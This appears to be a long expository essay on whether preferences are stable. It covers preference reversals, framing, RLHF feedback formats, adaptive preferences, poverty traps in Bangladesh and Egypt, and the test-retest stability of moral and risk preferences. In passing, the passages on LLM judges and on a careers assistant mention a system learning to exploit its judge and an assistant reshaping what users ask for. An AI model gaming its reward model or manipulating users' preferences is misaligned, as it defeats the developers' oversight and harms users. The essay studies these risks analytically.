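Circular preferences, which have been one way to defend the idea of a fixed ranking, explained only 10 per cent of the reversals in a 1990 study by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman. Someone with circular preferences prefers the safer bet to the long shot, the long shot to some sum of money, and that sum to the safer bet. The study tested for this by adding a cash offer between a person's two prices. The student who priced the bets at 550 and 400 points, for example, could be offered 475 points instead of either bet. If the student takes the points over the long shot, the price of 550 was higher than the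 student's choices support. In the other 90 per cent of reversals, people's prices disagreed with their choices between a bet and cash, mostly because they had priced the long shot too high. Slovic adds that calling a price "too high" in this sense does not make the choice the true preference.

The explanation based on starting points also predicts fewer reversals when the prizes are not money. When researchers offered prizes such as a dinner for two or a week of free films, the share of reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

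### Lives saved and lives lost

The wording of the options can matter as much as the method of answering. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One group could save 200 people for certain or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another group could accept 400 deaths for certain or take a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. The options were the same, but only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain one.

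Slovic's review describes an experiment in which people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more per life saved. When the researchers asked people to choose, 67 per cent chose the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. When the missing number was the cost of the programme that saved more lives, anyone who wrote less than the actual 55 million dollars evidently considered it too expensive. Only 4 per cent of the answers from these groups implied choosing that programme.

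Slovic and colleagues' explanation for the gap is that people who must choose look for a reason, and saving more lives is a good one. Filling in a number makes them trade lives against money explicitly. A government that wanted to follow public opinion would make opposite decisions depending on which of the two surveys it used.

### What the format does to feedback on AI systems

Developers can similarly show people two replies and ask which is better, show one reply and ask for a score, or ask for comments. Bansal, Dang and Grover collected both scores and pairwise comparisons of chatbot replies for *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), and found that the two formats gave conflicting preferences about 60 per cent of the time. People gave more weight to accuracy when they compared replies, and to how densely a reply packed in information when they scored it. This resembles the road-safety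 result, in that accuracy is an easy reason to give for choosing one reply over another.

Developers also use language models as judges in place of people. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of features that such judges favour but that do not improve a reply. These features flipped preferences in about 35 per cent of cases when the judge compared two replies, but in only 9 per cent when it gave absolute scores. This is a reason to prefer scores when a system might learn to exploit its judge. The result does not show that people's scores are closer to what they want, and scores that rarely change may also miss real differences.

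People's ratings can also change with the wording of what they are rating. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. The researchers picked out three pairs of requests that they judged to mean the same thing. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a more technically worded version. Three pairs is a small sample, and the two reactor requests do not mean exactly the same thing. Some of the gaps may also come from carelessness, although the researchers report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

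The inconsistency in that dataset did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that preferring A in three contexts out of four can be a real but weak preference, and reasonable to train on. They object to training on variation that follows the wording or the order of presentation, because the AI system learns from that variation too. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

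Written comments may not be a reliable check on people's preferences, because people can end up defending choices they did not make. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave 50 people twenty pairs of chatbot replies each and asked them to choose the better reply in each pair. Four times per person, Wu then presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. Participants did not object in 91 per cent of these cases. One participant, who had compared two replies about why people call Lucifer the morning star, praised the rejected one as "specific and accurate" after the swap, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

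Wu's participants made their choices before the swap, so the 91 per cent is not an error rate for training labels. Some may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40 per cent showed some awareness of it. Still, the experiment suggests that a written reason is weak evidence of why someone made a choice. Wu also trained reward models on reversed labels. Reversing the 30 per cent of comparisons with the clearest winners left the models largely intact, but reversing the closest 30 per cent, whose labels a change of wording could most easily flip, nearly destroyed what the models had learned.

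### Changing the answer while the reward stays fixed

One defence of stable preferences is that formats change only how people express a preference. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) take this position in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They used a simple driving game in which a car loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal.

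Suppose the goal is ten moves away. In one clip, the car makes three moves straight towards it and scores −3. In another, the car makes three moves in the opposite direction, picks up two coins and scores −1. Under the pairwise formula, a viewer who adds up the points prefers the second clip with a probability of 88 per cent. A viewer who judges the quality of the driving sees that the first car can finish with 40 points and the second with only 36, and so prefers the first clip with a probability of 98 per cent. Both viewers accept the same rewards, but a reward model trained on one viewer's answers using the other's rule would learn the wrong reward function.

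Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people follow whichever rule the algorithm assumed. Showing people the relevant totals worked, and so did training them to apply the rule. Changing only the question also shifted their answers, but the effect was statistically significant only for some rules and settings. Most chatbot training uses single replies, for which these rules largely give the same answers, so the problem matters more for AI systems that carry out long tasks.

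In the game, the researchers know the rewards, so they can check whether a question format recovers them. Nobody has a known set of rewards to check against for a user who wants comfort after a bereavement. A developer who changes the question until the answers fit the algorithm may be measuring this user's preference more accurately, or may be helping to create it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) call elicitation "itself an intervention in preference formation".

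### Whether practice reveals a preference

Plott later became the best-known defender of a different explanation, his *discovered preference hypothesis* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care before they find out what those preferences are. Their first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, and their later answers are more stable. On this account, Lichtenstein and Slovic tested people at the beginning of this process.

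Market experiments provide some support. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in repeated auctions and found the usual reversals in the first round. Slovic reports that their experiments, and similar ones by Chu and Chu, eventually eliminated reversals through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

List found a related effect outside the laboratory in 2003, at a market for sports memorabilia. He gave each person one of two objects at random, so about half of them should have received the one they liked less. When he offered to swap it for the other, experienced traders accepted nearly half the time, but people with little experience usually kept what they had. Experience thus reduced people's attachment to their own possessions. The experiment did not test whether experience also removes the conflict between choices and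 prices.

These results show that practice can make people consistent, but people might become consistent either by discovering a preference or by settling on one. A trader who loses money in every round has good reason to adopt a fixed ranking, even without having had one before. An experiment could distinguish the two by having similar groups practise at different market prices. The groups should end up with similar rankings if they are discovering what they already wanted. If their rankings follow the prices instead, practice has helped to form them.

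Some uses of AI resemble a repeated market. A programmer may accept or reject dozens of suggestions in a day, soon find out whether the code works, and lose time over each bad decision. A listener who skips songs also gets quick feedback, at least about what is pleasant to hear now. In such cases, Plott's account gives developers a reason to trust the choices users make after gaining experience more than their first reactions.

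It gives much less support to judgements about whether a chatbot should refuse a request, stay neutral on abortion or tell a patient bad news bluntly. The annotator usually judges such a reply on behalf of a stranger, never learns what happened to that person, and faces no consequences for being inconsistent. Users, too, may ask an assistant only once whether to emigrate or how to divide an estate. Developers can train annotators until they agree with one another, but the driving-game experiments show that training can bring people close to either of two conflicting rules. Agreement among trained annotators may therefore reflect what the developer taught them. A developer who wants to know what they would otherwise prefer needs evidence from before the training or from a different kind of question.

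## The view that deprivation and institutions shape wants and limits

Families, employers and governments influence people for decades, far longer than the few days or weeks a developer spends training annotators. Many development economists and political philosophers think this history shapes both what people want and what they are able to do. They accept that people often give the same answer each time they are asked, but they worry that a steady answer may only describe what a person has got used to.

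The philosopher Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, gives three examples from India. Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her, and thought the abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less for heavier work and denied them promotion. She did not complain, because she assumed things would always be that way. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had not thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme reached them.

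If an interviewer had asked Jayamma about her wages in March and again in April, she would probably have given the same answer both times. That consistency would count as high retest reliability, but it would not explain how she came to expect so little.

### Wants that shrink to fit

In standard choice theory, closing off an option does not change how a person ranks it. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about people who come to value an option less because they cannot have it. In the fable behind the title, a fox decides that some grapes are sour because it cannot reach them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. He asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants adjust to what the society makes possible.

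The economist Amartya Sen argued that a government that judges people's welfare by how satisfied they are will underestimate the hardship of anyone who has given up hoping for more.

Elster reserved the term for a change that people neither intend nor notice. People can also come in other ways to want less, or appear to. The household without a refrigerator might now tell an interviewer that it does not need one, and the table gives four histories that could explain this answer.

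| Process | What happened to the family | If the shop begins to offer credit |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive preference | Wanting a refrigerator was frustrating, and the family gradually came to believe that chilled food tastes bad | It probably starts to want one again |
| Learning | It borrowed a refrigerator for a month and found that it preferred fresh food from the market | It still does not want one |
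| Deliberate self-change | It decided to live simply and practised wanting less | It still does not want one, and can explain why |
| Resignation | It has wanted a refrigerator all along but has stopped asking | It buys one |

The last column follows Elster, who expected adaptive preferences to reverse once the option returned, and preference changes that came from experience to last. This test is imperfect because a want that a family gave up twenty years ago may not return as soon as credit becomes available. New options also tend to bring new information, so a family that changes its mind may have either recovered an old want or learned something.

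Nussbaum's examples do not all fit Elster's definition. Vasanti thought the abuse was bad even while she put up with it, which is closer to resignation, and Nussbaum wonders whether "preference" is the right word for her attitude. The women in Andhra Pradesh had known no other way of living, so they had never given up a want as the fox did. After the programme taught them about hygiene and nutrition, they began to protest to the local government and ask for clean water, electricity and a health visitor, a change that looks much like learning. Jayamma is the hardest to place, because she knew how women were treated at the kiln but did not think it was wrong.

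These differences affect what better elicitation could achieve. A resigned person still ranks the options as before, and may reveal that ranking if an interviewer asks, "What would you want if you could have it?" Someone who lacks information may only need to be given it. If Jayamma's wants had really adapted, a more careful question would have produced a more accurate report of the adapted wants. Whether anyone should act on that report is a moral question rather than a psychological one.

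### How institutions form preferences

Samuel Bowles's *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) argues more broadly that markets and other economic institutions, besides allocating goods, affect people's values, tastes and personalities, including those of people who aren't deprived. Economists call preferences *endogenous* when the system being studied helps to produce them, and *exogenous* when the analysis takes them as given from outside that system.

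Bowles described several ways in which institutions can shape what people want. An institution frames the choices people face, so that looking after a neighbour's child may seem like a favour in one setting and a service with a price in another. Psychologists study this framing effect with questionnaires, but in an institution people meet the same frame every working day. Payment can also weaken the wish to do something for its own sake, and the tasks people do at work can influence what they value at home. Institutions also affect which values spread, because they influence which people meet, whom the young copy and who brings up children.

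A small calculation shows how copying could do this. Suppose that half of the traders in each of two towns are honest. In the first town, people deal with the same partners for years, and honest traders earn 5 for every 4 that cheats earn. In the second, people trade once with strangers, and these earnings are reversed. New traders copy those who do well, so each type spreads in proportion to its earnings. Each round therefore multiplies the ratio of honest traders to cheats by 5/4 in the first town and by 4/5 in the second. After ten rounds, about 90 per cent of traders are honest in the first town and about 10 per cent in the second.

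So far, Stigler and Becker could reply that only the incentives differ. Bowles's claim requires a lasting change in preferences that people carry into new situations. Suppose people from both towns move to a city where nobody can catch a cheat. If those from the town of long partnerships still deal honestly more often than the others, their old institutions have shaped their preferences as well as their incentives.

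If Bowles is right, the problem Lucas identified is worse than Lucas thought, because a policy that changes how people work, trade or bring up children may also change their preferences. An economist could then neither predict the policy's results from people's present preferences nor judge them by those preferences alone.

### The objection in AI alignment

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) brought adaptive preferences into the debate over what AI systems should follow. He compared six possible targets: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He had three main objections to relying on revealed preferences, the target of inverse reinforcement learning. People want some things that harm them, and they have preferences, some of them malicious, about how others should live. Quoting Sen,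 Gabriel also argued that people who have had few opportunities may want too little because they mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more than they have. An AI system that responded to their preferences could act on data that is "heavily compromised and reflects entrenched discrimination".

Suppose a careers assistant learns from workers at a kiln like Jayamma's. When it offers them a choice of replies, 90 per cent of men but 20 per cent of women pick the one about asking for promotion. A developer who notices this difference in the pooled data may add sex as an input to the reward model. The model then predicts both groups' choices accurately, and training with it teaches the assistant to stop mentioning promotion to women.

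In the Pell Grant example, recording income would have solved the problem, because the poorer students wanted the information. In the kiln example, recording context improves the predictions but worsens the advice. A test of predictive accuracy would not detect the worse advice, because the women do pick the other reply.

Gabriel's next candidate was what people would want if they were rational and informed. This would help with preferences that rest on ignorance, like those of the women in Andhra Pradesh before the programme arrived. But Gabriel pointed out that a developer would have to correct the preferences people show, and so would no longer be relying on observation alone.

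The problem can also grow after a system is released. Kanwal and Tran point out that a test of whether a system satisfies people's expressed preferences cannot show whether the system respects users or has changed what they ask for. If the careers assistant stops mentioning promotion, fewer women may think to ask about it, and the assistant's satisfaction scores could go up.

### Limits that depend on the order of events

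A person's history can also change their options without changing what they want. Let k be a stock of something that determines what a person can do, such as savings, health or standing in the community. In each period, k grows by 10 per cent if it is at least 100 and shrinks by 10 per cent if it is below 100. For example, a farmer with enough savings can buy good seed, while one without enough borrows at high interest and sells tools to repay the loan. Good or bad luck then raises or lowers k.

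Asha and Bina both start with 100. Asha loses 30 in one period and gains 20 in a later one. Bina has the same changes in the reverse order.

| | Start | After period 1 | After period 2 | Ten periods later, with no more shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha: −30, then +20 | 100 | 80 | 92 | 32 |
| Bina: +20, then −30 | 100 | 130 | 113 | 293 |

In the first period, Asha's stock grows to 110, and her loss reduces it to 80. Because 80 is below the threshold, the stock shrinks to 72 in the second period before her gain raises it to 92. Bina's stock grows to 110 in the first period, and her gain raises it to 130. In the second period it grows to 143, and her loss reduces it to 113.

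Suppose both women want to take a training course that costs 100, and they rank all their other options identically. At the end of the second period, only Bina can pay for the course.

The threshold causes most of this gap. If every stock grew by 10 per cent whatever its size, Asha would have 108 after two periods and Bina 113, because Bina's gain had longer to grow. Both could pay for the course, and Asha would stay about 4 per cent behind. With the threshold, the same two events leave Bina's stock growing and Asha's shrinking.

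### What a question about today leaves out

If an interviewer asks the two women whether they could spend 90 today, both will say yes. They will answer differently if asked about 100, but their answers will not show how either woman's situation will change.

Even an exact figure for k is not enough if thresholds differ. Suppose a neighbour, Chitra, also has a stock of 92, but lives near a market and needs only 80 for her stock to grow. In the next period her stock rises to 101 and she can pay for the course, while Asha's falls to 83. On the day of the interview, Chitra and Asha would have given the same answers to every question about what they could afford.

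Asking people twice can mislead an analyst more than asking them once. Between the ends of the first and second periods, Asha's stock rose from 80 to 92 and Bina's fell from 130 to 113. An analyst with only these figures would expect Asha to recover and Bina to decline, and would be wrong about both. To predict the right directions, the analyst has to know about two shocks, Asha's gain of 20 and Bina's loss of 30, and remove them. Without them, Asha's stock would have fallen to 72 and Bina's would have risen to 143.

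### A threshold at the price of a cow

Economists say that a household is in a *poverty trap* if poverty itself keeps it poor, so that it would prosper with a better start. Asha is in one. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) looked for such traps in rural Bangladesh, using a programme run by BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation. In 2007 BRAC offered very poor women in 20 randomly chosen areas training and a set of assets worth about 9,000 taka, or 490 dollars after adjusting for local prices. Women in another 20 areas had to wait several years. Of the eligible women, 91 per cent chose a cow. The researchers followed 6,000 poor households and, over 11 years, surveyed the women who received assets.

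They described the growth of a household's productive assets K, such as livestock, tools and land, with this equation:

K(next period) = s × A × f(K) + (1 − δ) × K

Here f(K) is what a household can produce with its assets, A is its productivity, s is the share of income it saves, and δ is the share of assets that wears out. If each extra asset adds less output than the one before, households with the same s and A end up with the same wealth however much they start with. But if some assets pay off only above a certain scale, a plot of future assets against present assets can be S-shaped, with a threshold in the middle. Households below the threshold lose assets, and households above it gain them.

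This is difficult to test because households near a threshold move away from it, leaving few there to study. In these villages, households owned either a great deal or almost nothing, and hardly any were in between. Receiving a cow moved more than 3,000 households into that gap, where the researchers could observe what happened next.

Balboni and colleagues estimated the threshold at 9,309 taka, slightly above the 9,000 taka a typical cow cost. The gift lifted about two thirds of the households above it. Over the next four years, households above the threshold increased their assets by 16 per cent on average, while those below it lost 14 per cent. After 11 years, the gap in productive assets between the two groups had widened by about 10,700 taka.

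Most of the households that fell short were about 300 taka short, roughly the price of a cart or a shed. The researchers' preferred explanation is that a woman with a cart can sell milk in distant markets and reinvest the money, whereas a woman with only a cow may not earn enough to keep it healthy. A cart has to be bought whole, and the women had little access to loans or rentals.

Before the programme, 98 per cent of the households relied entirely on casual wage labour. The researchers used a model of how people choose occupations to estimate that 90 per cent would have specialised in rearing livestock if they had owned as much as their richer neighbours. An analyst who inferred the women's preferences from their jobs would have concluded that nearly all of them preferred working in other people's fields and houses.

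### The dispute over the Bangladeshi threshold

BRAC's partners randomised which areas received cows, but not how much each household already owned, so households just above the threshold might have differed from those just below it in other ways. Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026) reanalysed the data in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps* and found two problems.

The threshold that Balboni and colleagues found depends on the scale used to measure assets. They used logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. Zero has no logarithm, and 8.4 per cent of households reported no assets after four years, so they used ln(assets/1,000 + 1). Suppose two households start with 9,000 taka each, and one loses everything while the other reaches 30,000. Their average wealth rises by 6,000 taka, but the average on this scale falls by 0.59. If the formula divides by 10,000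 instead of 1,000, the average rises by 0.05. When Karlan and colleagues used other divisors or plain taka, the curve no longer showed a threshold. In plain taka, households at every starting level gained on average.

The other problem is that the researchers valued each cow at the local price, which varied a lot. Of the 1,549 households that owned nothing beforehand, 769 counted as above the threshold and 780 as below it, purely because of where they lived. Areas with expensive cows had less river erosion and more educated household heads, and poor households there gained more wealth even without a cow from BRAC. Once Karlan and colleagues allowed for local cow prices, most of the long-run advantage of being above the threshold disappeared or became too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also found no convincing threshold in seven similar programmes, though they do not claim that this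 rules out poverty traps.

Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *Why do people stay poor?*, that the position of the curve depends on the scale. They show that, under certain assumptions, the curve in logarithms describes a household of median productivity, while the curve in plain taka describes one of average productivity, which a few very successful households pull upwards. They also accept that an S-shaped curve proves little when people differ. The average curve can be S-shaped even though nobody faces a threshold, if unproductive households always lose assets, productive ones always gain them, and the unproductive ones are mostly poor. Including productive households in the average can also hide a threshold that others face. Pooling the data on the fed and hungry person was misleading in much the same way.

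Balboni and colleagues still think that some of the households were trapped, because the two groups kept diverging for 11 years and a test that does not depend on the scale rejects the hypothesis that all households were heading for the same level of wealth. They concede that they cannot say "which households were trapped and where they live".

*How Big Does a “Big Push” Need to Be?* (Assaad, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 3,469 poor households in Egypt that avoids the weakness in the Bangladeshi comparison by also randomising the size of the gift. Some households received assets worth 11,000 Egyptian pounds (about 700 dollars), some half as much, and some nothing. If a threshold lay between the two amounts, households with the full gift should have pulled further ahead afterwards. Forty months later, both groups were better off than the households that received nothing, but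 assets had grown slightly more after the half gift. Comparing households by what they already owned, as earlier studies did, would have made the same data look consistent with a poverty trap.

This is better evidence than the Bangladeshi comparison, but it covers only thresholds between the half gift and the full gift. A cow in the area cost about five times the half gift, more than the full gift, so a threshold at that price would have been out of range.

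Edward Jee's work, which both teams discuss, combines data on nearly 75,000 households from 27 trials. Jee found signs of poverty traps in about half of the trials or slightly more, but only about a quarter of households within a given trial were trapped. Assaad and colleagues object that his method still compares households that start with different assets.

Asha's situation is therefore possible and probably real for some people, but the evidence does not support a single threshold that applies to the poor in general. Even where a threshold exists, it may not be the most important limit. In the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*, David McKenzie points out that Bangladeshi households settled at two levels of assets, and the higher was only about 800 dollars, compared with 410 for the lower. The women had about half a year of schooling on average, and McKenzie thinks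 that lack of education and living in the wrong place did more to keep them poor than lack of a cart.

### Limits that last without a trap

Institutions can make hardship last longer even where nobody faces a poverty-trap threshold. In *Poverty traps are rare, but trappedness isn't*, Mengesha and Roy used twenty years of data from 27 European countries to measure how long people could expect to remain deprived. Among countries with the same share of deprived people, this time differed by up to a factor of four, and household characteristics did not fully explain the difference.

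For example, suppose two countries each have 1,000 households, of which 100 are deprived. In the first country, 40 households escape deprivation each year and 40 others fall into it, so a deprived household has a 40 per cent chance of escaping in any year and can expect to wait two and a half years. In the second, only ten escape and ten fall in each year, so the expected wait is ten years. A survey of what people can afford today would find the same level of hardship in both countries. But a deprived person in the first could reasonably delay a purchase until things improve, while doing so in the second would be much less reasonable.

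### When low aims keep people poor

Wants and limits can also reinforce each other. In *Poverty and Aspirations Failure* (2016), the economists Dalton, Ghosal and Mani model rich and poor people as having the same preferences and making the same mistake. Both groups decide how hard to work as though their aims were fixed, overlooking that achieving more would raise those aims. The mistake harms the poor more, and they can end up in what the economists call *aspirations failure*, aiming for less than they could achieve.

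Suppose, as a simplified example, that hard work increases a person's stock by half. The effort feels like a burden of 25 to someone with low aims but only 15 to someone with high aims, because work is easier to bear when it seems to bring progress. People's aims then adjust to what they have achieved.

Hard work counts as a loss of 25 for someone with low aims and 15 for someone with high aims. Someone with a stock of 100 would gain 50 from it, so the effort is worthwhile even with low aims. That person works hard, succeeds and begins to aim higher. Someone with a stock of 40 would gain only 20. With low aims, that person does not try, and the low aims persist. With high aims, the same person would work hard and be better off by 5. If the stock is below 30, hard work is not worthwhile even with high aims.

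In this example, encouragement alone is enough for people with stocks between 30 and 50, but those with less than 30 need more resources first. Dalton and colleagues also worked out when raising aspirations is enough to free someone from a trap. They concluded that low aspirations are a consequence of poverty, contrary to the common belief that people are poor because they lack ambition.

The model implies a problem for an assistant that begins by asking users for their goals. A person with a stock of 40 can truthfully say that extra work is not worth it, given their current aims. If the assistant plans around that answer, it gives the person no reason to aim higher. Someone with a stock of 20 might give the same answer, and for them the modest plan would be right.

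### Whether recording the stock solves the problem

A good reply from those who think preferences are stable is that Asha and Bina always wanted the same things. If a designer includes k in the state, one unchanging reward function fits both women, and k determines which options each can take. Becker and Murphy treated past smoking in the same way. Once k is known, the order of the shocks no longer matters, because two people with a stock of 92 and the same threshold face the same future however they got there. On this view, path dependence is a sign that the designer has left out a state variable.

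This is logically right, but to use it a designer needs to measure the stock itself, which is easy for savings and hard for health or for standing with relatives and employers. The designer also needs to measure each person's threshold. Balboni and colleagues estimated lower thresholds for women who had some schooling, saved more of their income or lived where livestock earned more, so a single figure for everyone would be wrong. The size and timing of shocks are needed too, because without that data Asha seems to be recovering. Finally, the designer needs to know how the stock changes when nothing unusual happens, which takes repeated observation over years and preferably an experiment that moves people across the supposed threshold. Researchers in Bangladesh had all of this to some degree, and economists still disagree about whether they found a threshold.

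Developers who train a chatbot on anonymous comparisons have almost none of this information. A personal assistant with access to a user's bank account could track savings and many shocks over time, which might be enough for advice about a household budget. It would still lack data on whether an employer would promote the user or whether their family would object to a job in another town.

Adaptive preferences make the reply harder to use, because k then has to affect how a person ranks options as well as which options she has. A single function u(x, k) could in principle describe Vasanti both when she put up with abuse and after she left her husband, when she spent much of her time helping other women report abuse to the police. It would correctly predict what she would say at each stage. But it would contain two conflicting rankings of the same options, and a developer would still have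 to choose between them.

The present value of k may not be enough either. The fox wanted the grapes before it gave up on them, while the women in Andhra Pradesh had never had clean water. If people who have lost something want it differently from people who never had it, two people with a stock of 92 may disagree because one has fallen from 130 and the other has risen from 60. A designer could add the highest level a person has ever reached, and perhaps how long ago that was, since both can be collected in a household survey.

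## Whether people give the same answers when asked again

The interviewer who records a household's savings can ask the same questions again a month later. Matching answers would not show that a preference is unaffected by past hardship, as Jayamma's case illustrates. But if the answers differ, any developer who asks only once has a problem, whichever view of preferences is right.

### Which patient should get the kidney

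In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, people made 60 comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the list of their features to make repeated questions harder to recognise.

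They meant three of the six comparisons to be easy and three to be hard. In one easy comparison, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 30 hours a week, while the second would gain 10 years and be unable to work. In one hard comparison, the first patient had waited longer and had an elderly dependent, but the second would gain twice as many years of life.

For each comparison, the researchers calculated how often each person chose the patient they favoured overall. Among the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions, the average was about 99 per cent for the easy comparisons and 86 to 88 per cent for the hard ones. Only five people never changed an answer. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put the rate of changed answers in controversial cases at 10 to 18 per cent, although their averages for individual cases range only from 10 to 14 per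 cent.

A stability of 86 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would score about 59 per cent over twenty repetitions, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. And if a person makes their usual choice 86 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, any two of their answers will match only about 76 per cent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

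People do not seem to change their answers because they are rushing. In the hard comparison above, they took 13.7 seconds on average over answers that went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the others. The closeness of the decision explains more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted the pairwise formula to each person's answers and found that people changed their minds more when the formula gave the two patients similar scores. The choice still matters to the patients in these cases, even if the person choosing is nearly indifferent. Developers also can't leave these cases out, because they are the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

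### Whether the rule behind the answers changes

People might waver over hard cases while following the same rule, or the rule itself might change. To investigate, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session. They used the models to predict the choice for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in the larger study, and counted how often two models agreed. For comparison, they simulated people who always followed a fixed rule and trained models on their answers in the same way.

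| Models compared | Agreement, first study | Agreement, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Same invented person, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Same real person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different real people | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The invented people's models differ on more than a tenth of the pairs, because sixty answers are too few to learn a rule exactly. Real people's models differ more often, which the researchers take as evidence that people change their rule between sessions. But the invented people never made mistakes, and a real person who kept to one rule but sometimes made mistakes on hard cases would also produce models that differ more often.

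In the table, people agree with themselves only six points more than they agree with strangers, but the true difference is probably larger. The measured difference is small partly because the models in the last row learned from all of a person's sessions, so they contain less error than the models in the row above, which learned from one session each.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. Models from sessions further apart also agreed less with each other. Random slips would not produce this pattern, because they are equally likely on any day. However, the effect was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

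These changes make people harder to predict. AI models' error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people least stable in both their answers and their models than for the 147 most stable. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone who departs from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time will be wrong that often. But in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also increased as more questions went by after training, an increase that more training data from the first day would not have prevented.

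Even the most stable people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have got tired and taken shortcuts, in which case a developer should prefer their early answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Both explanations fit the recorded choices, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

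### Separating error from change

The kidney studies lasted about two weeks, but some household surveys question the same people repeatedly over twenty years. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 such surveys, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of appetite for risk. In *propensity* measures, people say how willing they are to take risks. In *frequency* measures, they report how often they do risky things, such as drinking or gambling. *Behavioural* measures record what people do in a task, such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon.

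The researchers estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the variation between people's scores that does not come from random error. It was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural measures. Reliability varied most by topic among the frequency measures, from 0.18 for ethical behaviour to 0.91 for smoking.

A reliability of 0.25 does not mean that people's attitudes to risk keep changing. Suppose a person's score is the sum of a true value and a random error, and that across people the true values have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 3. Reliability is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If everyone takes the test again with exactly the same true value and a new error, the two sets of scores will correlate at 0.25. In general,

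retest correlation = reliability × correlation between the true values

If the true values were perfectly stable, the retest correlation would therefore be 0.25. If they changed enough to correlate at only 0.8, the retest correlation would fall to 0.20, and a small study could not detect the difference.

Researchers can separate error from change by retesting people after different lengths of time. Random error lowers the retest correlation by the same proportion however long the gap, whereas real change usually builds up. For example, Kirby measured how people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. According to *Reliability assessment of temporal discounting measures in virtual reality environments*, the retest correlation was 0.77 after five weeks and 0.71 after a year, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation had appeared within five weeks.

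People's moods and circumstances change within five weeks, so some of the early shortfall may be real fluctuation rather than error. Retests on the same day fit this explanation. In *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, 58 students answered questions of this kind twice in one visit, and the agreement between their two results ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. The highest figures came from an algorithm that chose each question based on earlier answers. The students may have remembered what they said half an hour earlier, but the results suggest that good questions can measure a person's patience on a given day quite precisely.

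Bagaïni and colleagues used a model that separates error from change in this way. They found that retest correlations fell as the time between tests grew, especially for propensity and frequency measures, which indicates real change as well as error. People's descriptions of their own appetite for risk were most stable in middle age.

### Why measures of risk disagree

If measurement error is the only problem, averaging more measurements will solve it. Averaging twelve tasks with a reliability of 0.25 would give a score with a reliability of 0.80, provided that the tasks measure the same thing and their errors are independent. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them six months later. The average retest correlation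 was 0.68 for propensity measures, 0.65 for frequency measures and 0.46 for behavioural measures. The retest correlation was higher, at 0.85, for a score that summarised what the measures had in common.

That score reflected the questionnaires and the reports of risky habits, but hardly any of the behavioural tasks. When the researchers combined several lottery tasks into a separate score, its retest correlation was not much higher than those of the individual tasks. People's choices between lotteries seem to have little to do with what they mean when they call themselves cautious.

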